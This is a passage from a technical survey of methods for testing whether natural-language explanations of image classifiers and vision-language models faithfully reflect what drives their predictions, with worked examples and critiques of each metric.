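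The change in probability also matters. If the predicted class stays the same but its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the explanation has probably identified something the network uses. If the probability doesn't change, either redundant evidence elsewhere in the image or a false explanation could be responsible. A rise, like the one Fong and Vedaldi saw when they obscured the truck's bumper, is harder to reconcile with the explanation, because redundant evidence can keep a probability high but wouldn't raise it. The fill might still have caused the rise, so the rise should count heavily against the explanation only if it persists with a different fill.

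A flip in the highlighting test is a milder objection, because every reason in the text can still be true.

For the lakeside photograph, the strongest evidence against the explanation would be that covering the water left the logit for "lakeside" unchanged, both with the mountains visible and with them hidden. The mountains could not then have been masking the water's influence, and the explanation could hold only if some other cue could also replace the water. If the logit fell, the covered region would matter, but the network might still have responded to the blue. Evidence against the word "water" would have to come from an experiment that removed the water and left the blue.

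## Other interventions: masking neurons, removing objects, editing evidence

An experimenter who wanted to remove the water from a lakeside photograph but keep the blue would have to edit the picture. Another option is to leave the picture unchanged and alter the network. Both approaches avoid some of the problems of covering regions with white rectangles, but they introduce new ones.

### Masking neurons

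Wojciechowski and colleagues ran a second test alongside the covering test. Annotators read an explanation and then used a list of MILAN's neuron descriptions to choose up to five neurons they thought had most influenced the prediction. The experimenters switched off the chosen neurons by setting them to zero, then had the network classify the unaltered photograph again.

| System | Flip rate | Mean probability drop |
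|---|---|---|
| 2024 system | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| NLX-GPT | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Masking neurons separates the systems much better than covering regions does. Covering what a caption mentioned flipped half of the predictions, but masking the neurons annotators chose after reading a caption flipped only a fifth. If we again treat captions as unfaithful explanations, a flip multiplies the odds that an explanation is faithful by 0.66/0.20 = 3.3, compared with 1.76 for the covering test.

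Masking neurons doesn't require drawing a region, so the covered area, the crop and the fill colour can't affect the result. Zero is also a more natural substitute for a neuron's output than white is for a region, because no pixel value means that nothing was detected. A filter in a ResNet18 outputs zero when it detects nothing, so later layers receive the same value from a masked neuron as from one that detected nothing.

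The number of masked neurons could distort the comparison in the same way as the covered area. A caption about a mountain range and a cloudy sky gives an annotator two things to look for, while the 2024 system's texts give more. Wojciechowski and colleagues therefore also report the results by number of neurons. The effect grew with each neuron when annotators used their own system's texts, but with the other two systems' texts, the first neuron had a small effect and the rest added almost nothing. They attribute the small effect to classes closely tied to one pattern, such as the class "sea" and a neuron described as "water". An annotator could make that match from the class name alone.

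The wording of the list is a bigger problem. GPT-4 wrote the texts from MILAN's descriptions, and the annotators chose from a list of MILAN's descriptions. Someone who has read about an "indent in an hourglass shape" only has to find the same phrase on the list. The other two systems use different wording, so the list may contain several loose matches or none.

An explanation could do very well on this test and still mean nothing to a reader. If the descriptions were code numbers and an explanation cited neurons 41, 305 and 470, annotators would pick exactly the right neurons. Wrong descriptions don't lower the score either. If MILAN describes a neuron that detects sea life as "similar color patterns", the same phrase appears in the text and on the list, so the annotator still finds the neuron.

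The probability drop may also be partly built in. The example in GPT-4's prompt refers to the network's last layer. If that is where the selected neurons are, the logit of class c is a weighted sum of their average activations:

logit_c = b_c + Σ_j w_cj a_j

Here a_j is the average activation of neuron j, w_cj is its weight for class c, and b_c is a constant. Masking neuron j lowers the logit by w_cj a_j. Apart from the constant, this product is also the neuron's relevance, because layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the logit in proportion to these contributions. The system would then select exactly the neurons whose masking lowers the logit most, and the experiment would mainly show that annotators could recover those neurons from the text. That would be useful to know, since GPT-4 leaves things out, but it would provide little evidence about whether the words are true.

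Masking a neuron still might not flip the prediction, because it affects other classes too. If a neuron has an average activation of 2 and weights of 0.5 for "lakeside" and 0.4 for "seashore", masking it lowers the two logits by 1 and 0.8, so the lead of "lakeside" over "seashore" shrinks by only 0.2.

Two changes would make the test more informative. Rewording the explanations before the annotators see them would prevent them from simply matching words. Masking the five most relevant neurons without using annotators would show the largest effect a text could have had, and therefore how much of that effect the text lost.

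### Changing the input and then checking the text

The covering test and neuron masking both start from what the explanation cites. A counterfactual test by Atanasova and colleagues starts instead from a change to the input. It inserts words into a text until the model's prediction changes, then checks whether the model's new explanation mentions any of the inserted words. If it doesn't, the explanation has left out something that changed the prediction, and the test counts it as unfaithful.

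In one example, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The first sentence describes a musician in a black suit, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neither". Adding "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to "contradiction", which is reasonable. But the new explanation was that a man is not a tall person, with no mention of blue.

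Atanasova and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and also used a language model trained to find effective insertions. Together, these methods changed the prediction for 57% to 67% of the inputs, depending on the task and the model. For 31% to 59% of all inputs, they found an insertion that changed the prediction but did not appear in the explanation. These percentages depend on how good the search is and cover only influences that the test introduced, so they are not overall rates of unfaithfulness. An inserted word might also act indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues argue that the explanation should mention the word even then, and they expect such indirect effects to be rarer with insertions than with deletions.

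Siegel and colleagues found two flaws in this test. An explanation that repeats the whole input always mentions the inserted word, so it gets a perfect score without showing what mattered. The test also counts a word as influential only if it flips the prediction, so a word that barely shifts the probabilities can count while one that shifts them a lot does not.

Their correlational counterfactual test measures influence on a continuous scale instead. Let P and Q be the model's probabilities before and after the insertion. The influence is the total variation distance,

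TVD = ½ Σ_c |P(c) − Q(c)|

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to classes that had none before. In one example, the test changed "four horses" to "four joyous horses" in a text, and the model had to decide whether the horses were scrawny. The distance was 0.7, and the new explanation said that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny. The score for a model is the correlation, over many insertions, between the distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.

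Suppose four inserted words have distances of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. If the explanations mention only the first two, which are the influential ones, the correlation is 0.96. If they mention only the first and third, it falls to 0.19. Unlike the covering test, this measure has a safeguard against explanations that always repeat the input, which gain nothing because their mentions don't vary with the distance.

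The largest version of Llama 2, a family of language models, failed the original test least often on a set of commonsense questions, where 24% of explanations omitted an influential word, compared with 29% on the task with pairs of sentences. But the commonsense explanations did worse on the new score, with a correlation of only 0.08, against 0.41 for the sentence pairs. They were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned influential and unimportant words almost equally often.

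*Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations for Vision Language Models* (Süss, 2026) adapts both tests to images. An automated system removes an object from a photograph instead of inserting words, and the resulting picture still looks realistic. Süss tested seven vision-language models on SNLI-VE, a task in which a model decides whether a sentence follows from a photograph, contradicts it, or neither. Faithfulness scores were generally high, but the tests repeatedly found unfaithful explanations.

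Explanations were more faithful when the models answered first and explained afterwards. Siegel and colleagues had found the same for all three sizes of Llama 2 on the sentence pairs, but the opposite when the task was to spot which of two sentences violates common sense. So the best order seems to depend on the task.

Removing an object avoids adding a flat white rectangle and its edges. It also gives the model evidence that the object is absent, which a rectangle does not. But the object's colour, texture and shape still disappear together, along with its shadow if the editing is thorough. The method can't remove "straight features" or a colour that fills the whole scene. It also loses the advantage that Atanasova and colleagues saw in insertions. Treating the picture without the object as the starting point and the original photograph as the altered version can recover that advantage.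 The object is then an insertion, and a faithful explanation of the photograph should mention the object if it changed the model's answer.

### Editing the cited evidence

Removing a whole object can't show whether its shape or its colour mattered. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, change one cited attribute and leave the rest of the scene intact, as far as an image editor can. Their test develops a method that Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) had introduced in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. It works as follows:

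1. A vision-language model answers a question about an image and explains its answer in the same conversation.
2. A language model lists the visual evidence that the explanation cites. Each item is an object or one of its attributes, such as a car's red colour.
3. An image editor changes one item, following a written instruction.
4. A program checks that the edit stayed local.
5. The vision-language model answers the question about the new image and explains its answer again.
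6. A language model judges whether the new answer and the new explanation fit the new image.

In one example, the model justified its answer by citing the strings of a racket. The editor replaced the strings with a solid surface like that of a paddle. The model gave the same answer and again cited the strings.

The new answer can be the same as the old one. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, and the editor removes the headlights, "car" is still a valid answer because the tyres and windscreen are enough, but the new explanation must no longer cite the headlights. Allowing the same answer accounts for redundant evidence, which can make a true explanation fail the covering test. The answer and the explanation each score 1 if they fit the edited image and 0 otherwise. The two scores are multiplied, so an edit scores 1 only if both fit.

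Ding and colleagues used 300 pairs of images and questions, with up to two edits each. The table gives the mean scores.

| Model | All | Everyday scenes | Driving | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
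| Gemma3-27B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

Answers matched the edited image more often than explanations did, so models sometimes corrected their answer but still cited evidence that had been removed. Much stronger models were available by late 2026 and may do better.

The scores depend somewhat on which language model extracts the evidence and judges the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 or 0.61 with one model and 0.53 or 0.54 with another. Changing the image editor made hardly any difference. People agreed with the automated judgements about as well as with each other. Two annotators gave the same verdict on 88 of 100 edits, and the automated verdict matched theirs on 83 of those 88.

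The check on locality is loose. A program outlines the object, and the edit passes if it changes more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and less than 30% of those outside. If the object fills a fifth of the picture, an edit that changes 15% of the object and 25% of everything else passes, even though it alters almost seven times as many pixels outside the object as inside. *V-SEAM* (2025) warns that editing by text instruction can unintentionally change the background or the main object. The damage was probably limited in practice, because the automatic check agreed with one annotator on whether an edit was valid in 90% of cases and with the other in 95%.

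A more basic difficulty is that the judge compares the answer with the picture, not with the model's reasons. Suppose a model recognises cows by the grass they stand on, and its explanation cites the grass. The editor replaces the grass with sand, and the model's answer changes to "camel". This confirms that the explanation was true, but the model scores 0 because the picture still shows a cow and the new answer isn't justified. The covering test would have counted the same change in the explanation's favour.

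A model that describes every picture correctly and always gives a sensible reason would also pass each time, whether or not those reasons determined its answers. A low score, in turn, can mean that the model failed to detect the edit. In a side experiment with 48 driving scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B counted vehicle axles correctly in 69% of the original images but in 34.5% of the edited ones. The test therefore measures a mixture of perception and faithfulness, and the low scores on spatial relations may mostly reflect perception.

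Ding and colleagues treat a failed test as evidence that the explanation doesn't match the model's behaviour. They don't treat a pass as proof that the explanation reflects the model's internal causes, because it means only that the edits they tried revealed no inconsistency.

### Asking a model to predict its own answers

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, ask a vision-language model what it would answer if it had different inputs, then supply those inputs and compare the two answers. This avoids having to judge whether an explanation fits an image. The test doesn't depend on whether either answer is correct, so a model that relied on the grass and predicted its own mistake would pass.

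The researchers tested ten models on four tasks. One task was to name a film's genres from its poster and a plot summary. The model received only the poster or only the summary, and predicted which genres it would name if it had both. The table gives medians over models and conditions.

| Task | Answers that changed when the missing input was supplied |
|---|---|
| Film genres | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 34.4% |
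| Questions about driving scenes | 28.7% |
| Whether a function is even or odd | 7.4% |

The median rate at which models predicted a change was at most 9.6% on every task. In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and condition, answers changed more often than the model had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed.

Some of these figures look more dramatic than they are, because a film can have several genres and adding or dropping one counts as a changed answer. The prompt also included a hint that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed this hint for two models, the median predicted rate for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. But the actual rate still exceeded the predicted rate in 52 of 64 combinations with different wordings.

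In the two mathematical tasks, the picture and the text contained the same information, so it was reasonable to predict no change, but supplying the text changed up to 82% of one model's answers. That model was unstable in much the same way as the ResNet18 that changed most of its predictions when noise was added. A failed prediction can mean that a model can't identify what it relies on, or that its answers depend on details nobody could reasonably foresee.

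Models also described their past answers inaccurately. Given both the poster and the plot summary, they stated what they would have answered from each alone. By their account, neither input alone would have given the same genres as both together in 14.3% of cases. The actual figure was 38%.

This method withholds an entire input, so it doesn't require choosing a fill or deciding where a region ends. But it can test only very coarse claims, such as whether the picture mattered at all. Testing a claim about the water in a photograph would require hiding or editing the water, which brings back the earlier problems.

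In *On Measuring Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of this general kind show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether an explanation is faithful to the model's inner workings. Their later paper, *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), therefore calls what it measures in vision-language models self-consistency. Javadov and colleagues accept the point and make no claim about internal computation. The tests are still useful because they can identify explanations that wrongly predict a model's behaviour, which matters to users. But a model might predict its own behaviour well by learning how it usually answers, without any access to the reasons for its answers.

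### How newer explainers for image classifiers are tested

Several recent programs explain ordinary image classifiers without learning from human-written explanations, and their developers have tested them in very different ways.

*Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2025) trains a small network to convert class names into the classifier's weights for those classes. The small network can then convert any other text into the same form, and a language model searches for a sentence that matches the classifier's features for a given image. In the paper's example, a classifier had classified a turtle as a volcano, and the explanation cited fire, lava flows and a bright red glow.

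They measured faithfulness without altering the photograph or the network. One measure, CLIP-Score, rates how well the explanation fits the image using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with texts. For a ResNet50, their explanations scored 30.56, and those of four systems trained on human-written explanations scored between 28.38 and 28.53. But CLIP-Score doesn't use the classifier, so an accurate caption would score well too. The comparison is also unfair, because their system generates several sentences for each image and keeps the one with the highest CLIP-Score.

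Another measure comes closer to testing the classifier. An image generator draws a picture from the explanation, and the classifier processes it. The argument is that if the explanation is faithful, the picture should produce features similar to those of the original photograph. The ResNet50 explanations scored 0.708, within the range of 0.703 to 0.710 for the four trained systems. A good caption could also lead to a similar picture, so a high score would not show that the explanation cites what decided the class. In the turtle example, a direct test would be to remove the red tint and see whether "volcano" disappears.

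*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) describes TEXTER, a system that finds the internal features that contributed most to a prediction and generates an artificial image that activates them strongly. Language models write candidate phrases for the predicted class and the photograph, and TEXTER uses CLIP to pick the phrases that best match the artificial image.

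The main evaluation measures how well the phrases fit the artificial images. TEXTER did better than an older method, Text-To-Concept, which is unsurprising because TEXTER chose its phrases to match those images. Text-To-Concept picks phrases to match the whole photograph, and it did better when Yamauchi and colleagues compared the phrases with the original photographs instead. Neither comparison shows which phrases were faithful.

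TEXTER's developers also ran an automated covering test. They used a program called CLIPSeg to score how well each part of an image matches a phrase. They then deleted the best-matching parts first, or inserted them first into a blank image, and tracked the classifier's score for the class. The ranking let them delete equal areas for every text, which annotators' rectangles did not ensure. They also tested random phrases from the same list as a control. The table gives scores averaged over the whole procedure, so higher is better for insertion and lower is better for deletion.

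| Classifier | Insertion: random | Insertion: TEXTER | Deletion: random | Deletion: TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.469 | 0.508 | 0.278 | 0.246 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.482 | 0.490 | 0.300 | 0.280 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.508 | 0.549 | 0.338 | 0.288 |
| ViT | 0.384 | 0.405 | 0.292 | 0.270 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.432 | 0.470 | 0.319 | 0.293 |

TEXTER beat the random phrases every time, but only slightly. The random phrases were a demanding control because they also described classes the network had predicted. Text-To-Concept did slightly worse than random phrases on the ResNet-50. These small differences suggest how much of the effect of covering comes from hiding anything related to the class, a question the 2024 study left open.

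The same researchers acknowledge that this test, like other covering tests, can't separate descriptions of overlapping regions. Their later method, FaithTrace, which they present in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), changes the classifier's internal features instead of the image. Let z be the features that the classifier computes just before its final step. A simple formula, fitted in advance, translates z into CLIP's format, where one can measure how similar it is to a phrase t. The direction v_t is the small change to z that would increase this similarity fastest, scaled to length 1. The influence of the phrase on class c is then

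influence = ∇g_c(z) · v_t

where g_c(z) is the logit of class c and ∇g_c(z) shows how the logit responds to each feature. A positive value means that making the features more like the phrase raises the logit.

Suppose a classifier has only two features, one for orange plumage and one for seeds, with weights of 2 and 0.1 for "brambling", a kind of finch. If a phrase about plumage points entirely along the first feature and "birdseed" entirely along the second, their influences are 2 and 0.1, so the test can distinguish phrases even if they refer to the same pixels. For a real photograph of a brambling, FaithTrace selected "orange mottled plumage", while the two earlier methods produced explanations about birdseed and feeding on the ground.

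On a ResNet-18, the top phrase from FaithTrace had a mean influence of 0.161, compared with 0.062 for TEXTER, 0.024 for Text-To-Concept and −0.088 for random phrases. FaithTrace was bound to score highest because it picks the phrase with the highest influence, which is also what the evaluation measures. The more informative result is that TEXTER's top phrase had a negative influence in 31% of cases and Text-To-Concept's in 44%. By this measure, many of their explanations cited evidence against the predicted class.

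A high influence shows that more of a feature would favor the class, but the photograph may not contain that feature. For example, "orange breast" could score highly even if the brambling has its back to the camera. The measure also depends on how well the formula translates between the classifier and CLIP. It avoids the doubtful step of matching a phrase to a region, but it has to match the phrase to a direction instead, which is also doubtful.

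In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) use interventions to train a system that explains classifiers of combined images and text. The system passes the classifier's internal state to a language model, which writes the explanation, and trains a copy of the classifier's final layers to reach the same prediction from the language model's output. An algorithm copies some internal values from one input to another in both networks and adjusts the explainer until their outputs change in the same way. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues evaluate the result with an adapted version of the test by Atanasova and colleagues. However, the training links the prediction to the language model's raw output, so the finished sentence still needs its own test.

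### Which tests work for an ordinary classifier

The tests differ in what they require of the model.

| Test | Needs access to the network's internals | Needs an explanation of the altered image | Needs a model that answers questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering regions | no | no | no |
| Masking neurons | yes | no | no |
| Moving features towards a phrase | yes | no | no |
| Removing objects | no | depends on the version | no |
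| Editing cited evidence, as Ding and colleagues do it | no | yes | yes |
| Predicting one's own answers | no | no | yes |

Masking neurons and moving features suit an ordinary classifier whose weights are available. Researchers have so far used object removal mainly to test vision-language models, but it could also test ordinary classifiers. An experimenter could remove objects from a photograph one at a time, record the change in the class probabilities, and check whether the explanation of the original photograph mentions the objects that mattered. The correlation that Siegel and colleagues propose would then penalise explanations that list everything in the picture. *GIFT* (Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) explains image classifiers through related reasoning about altered inputs, and reports finding unexpected biases.

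Only self-prediction cannot be used without a model that can describe itself. The published editing test also needs such a model, but its edits are useful without one. For a classifier, the experimenter can measure the logit of the original class after the edit, whether or not the new answer is correct. The cow classifier that relies on grass would then get credit for an explanation that cites grass.

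For the lakeside photograph, an editor could replace the water with a blue tarpaulin of the same shade, or keep the water and make it brown. If the logit for "lakeside" falls with the tarpaulin but not with the brown water, that is evidence that the classifier is using the water and not just its color. Covering the region with a rectangle can't show this because it removes both. The edits might still disturb the classifier in ways that people don't notice, so the experimenter should also have the editor change something of similar size that the explanation doesn't cite.
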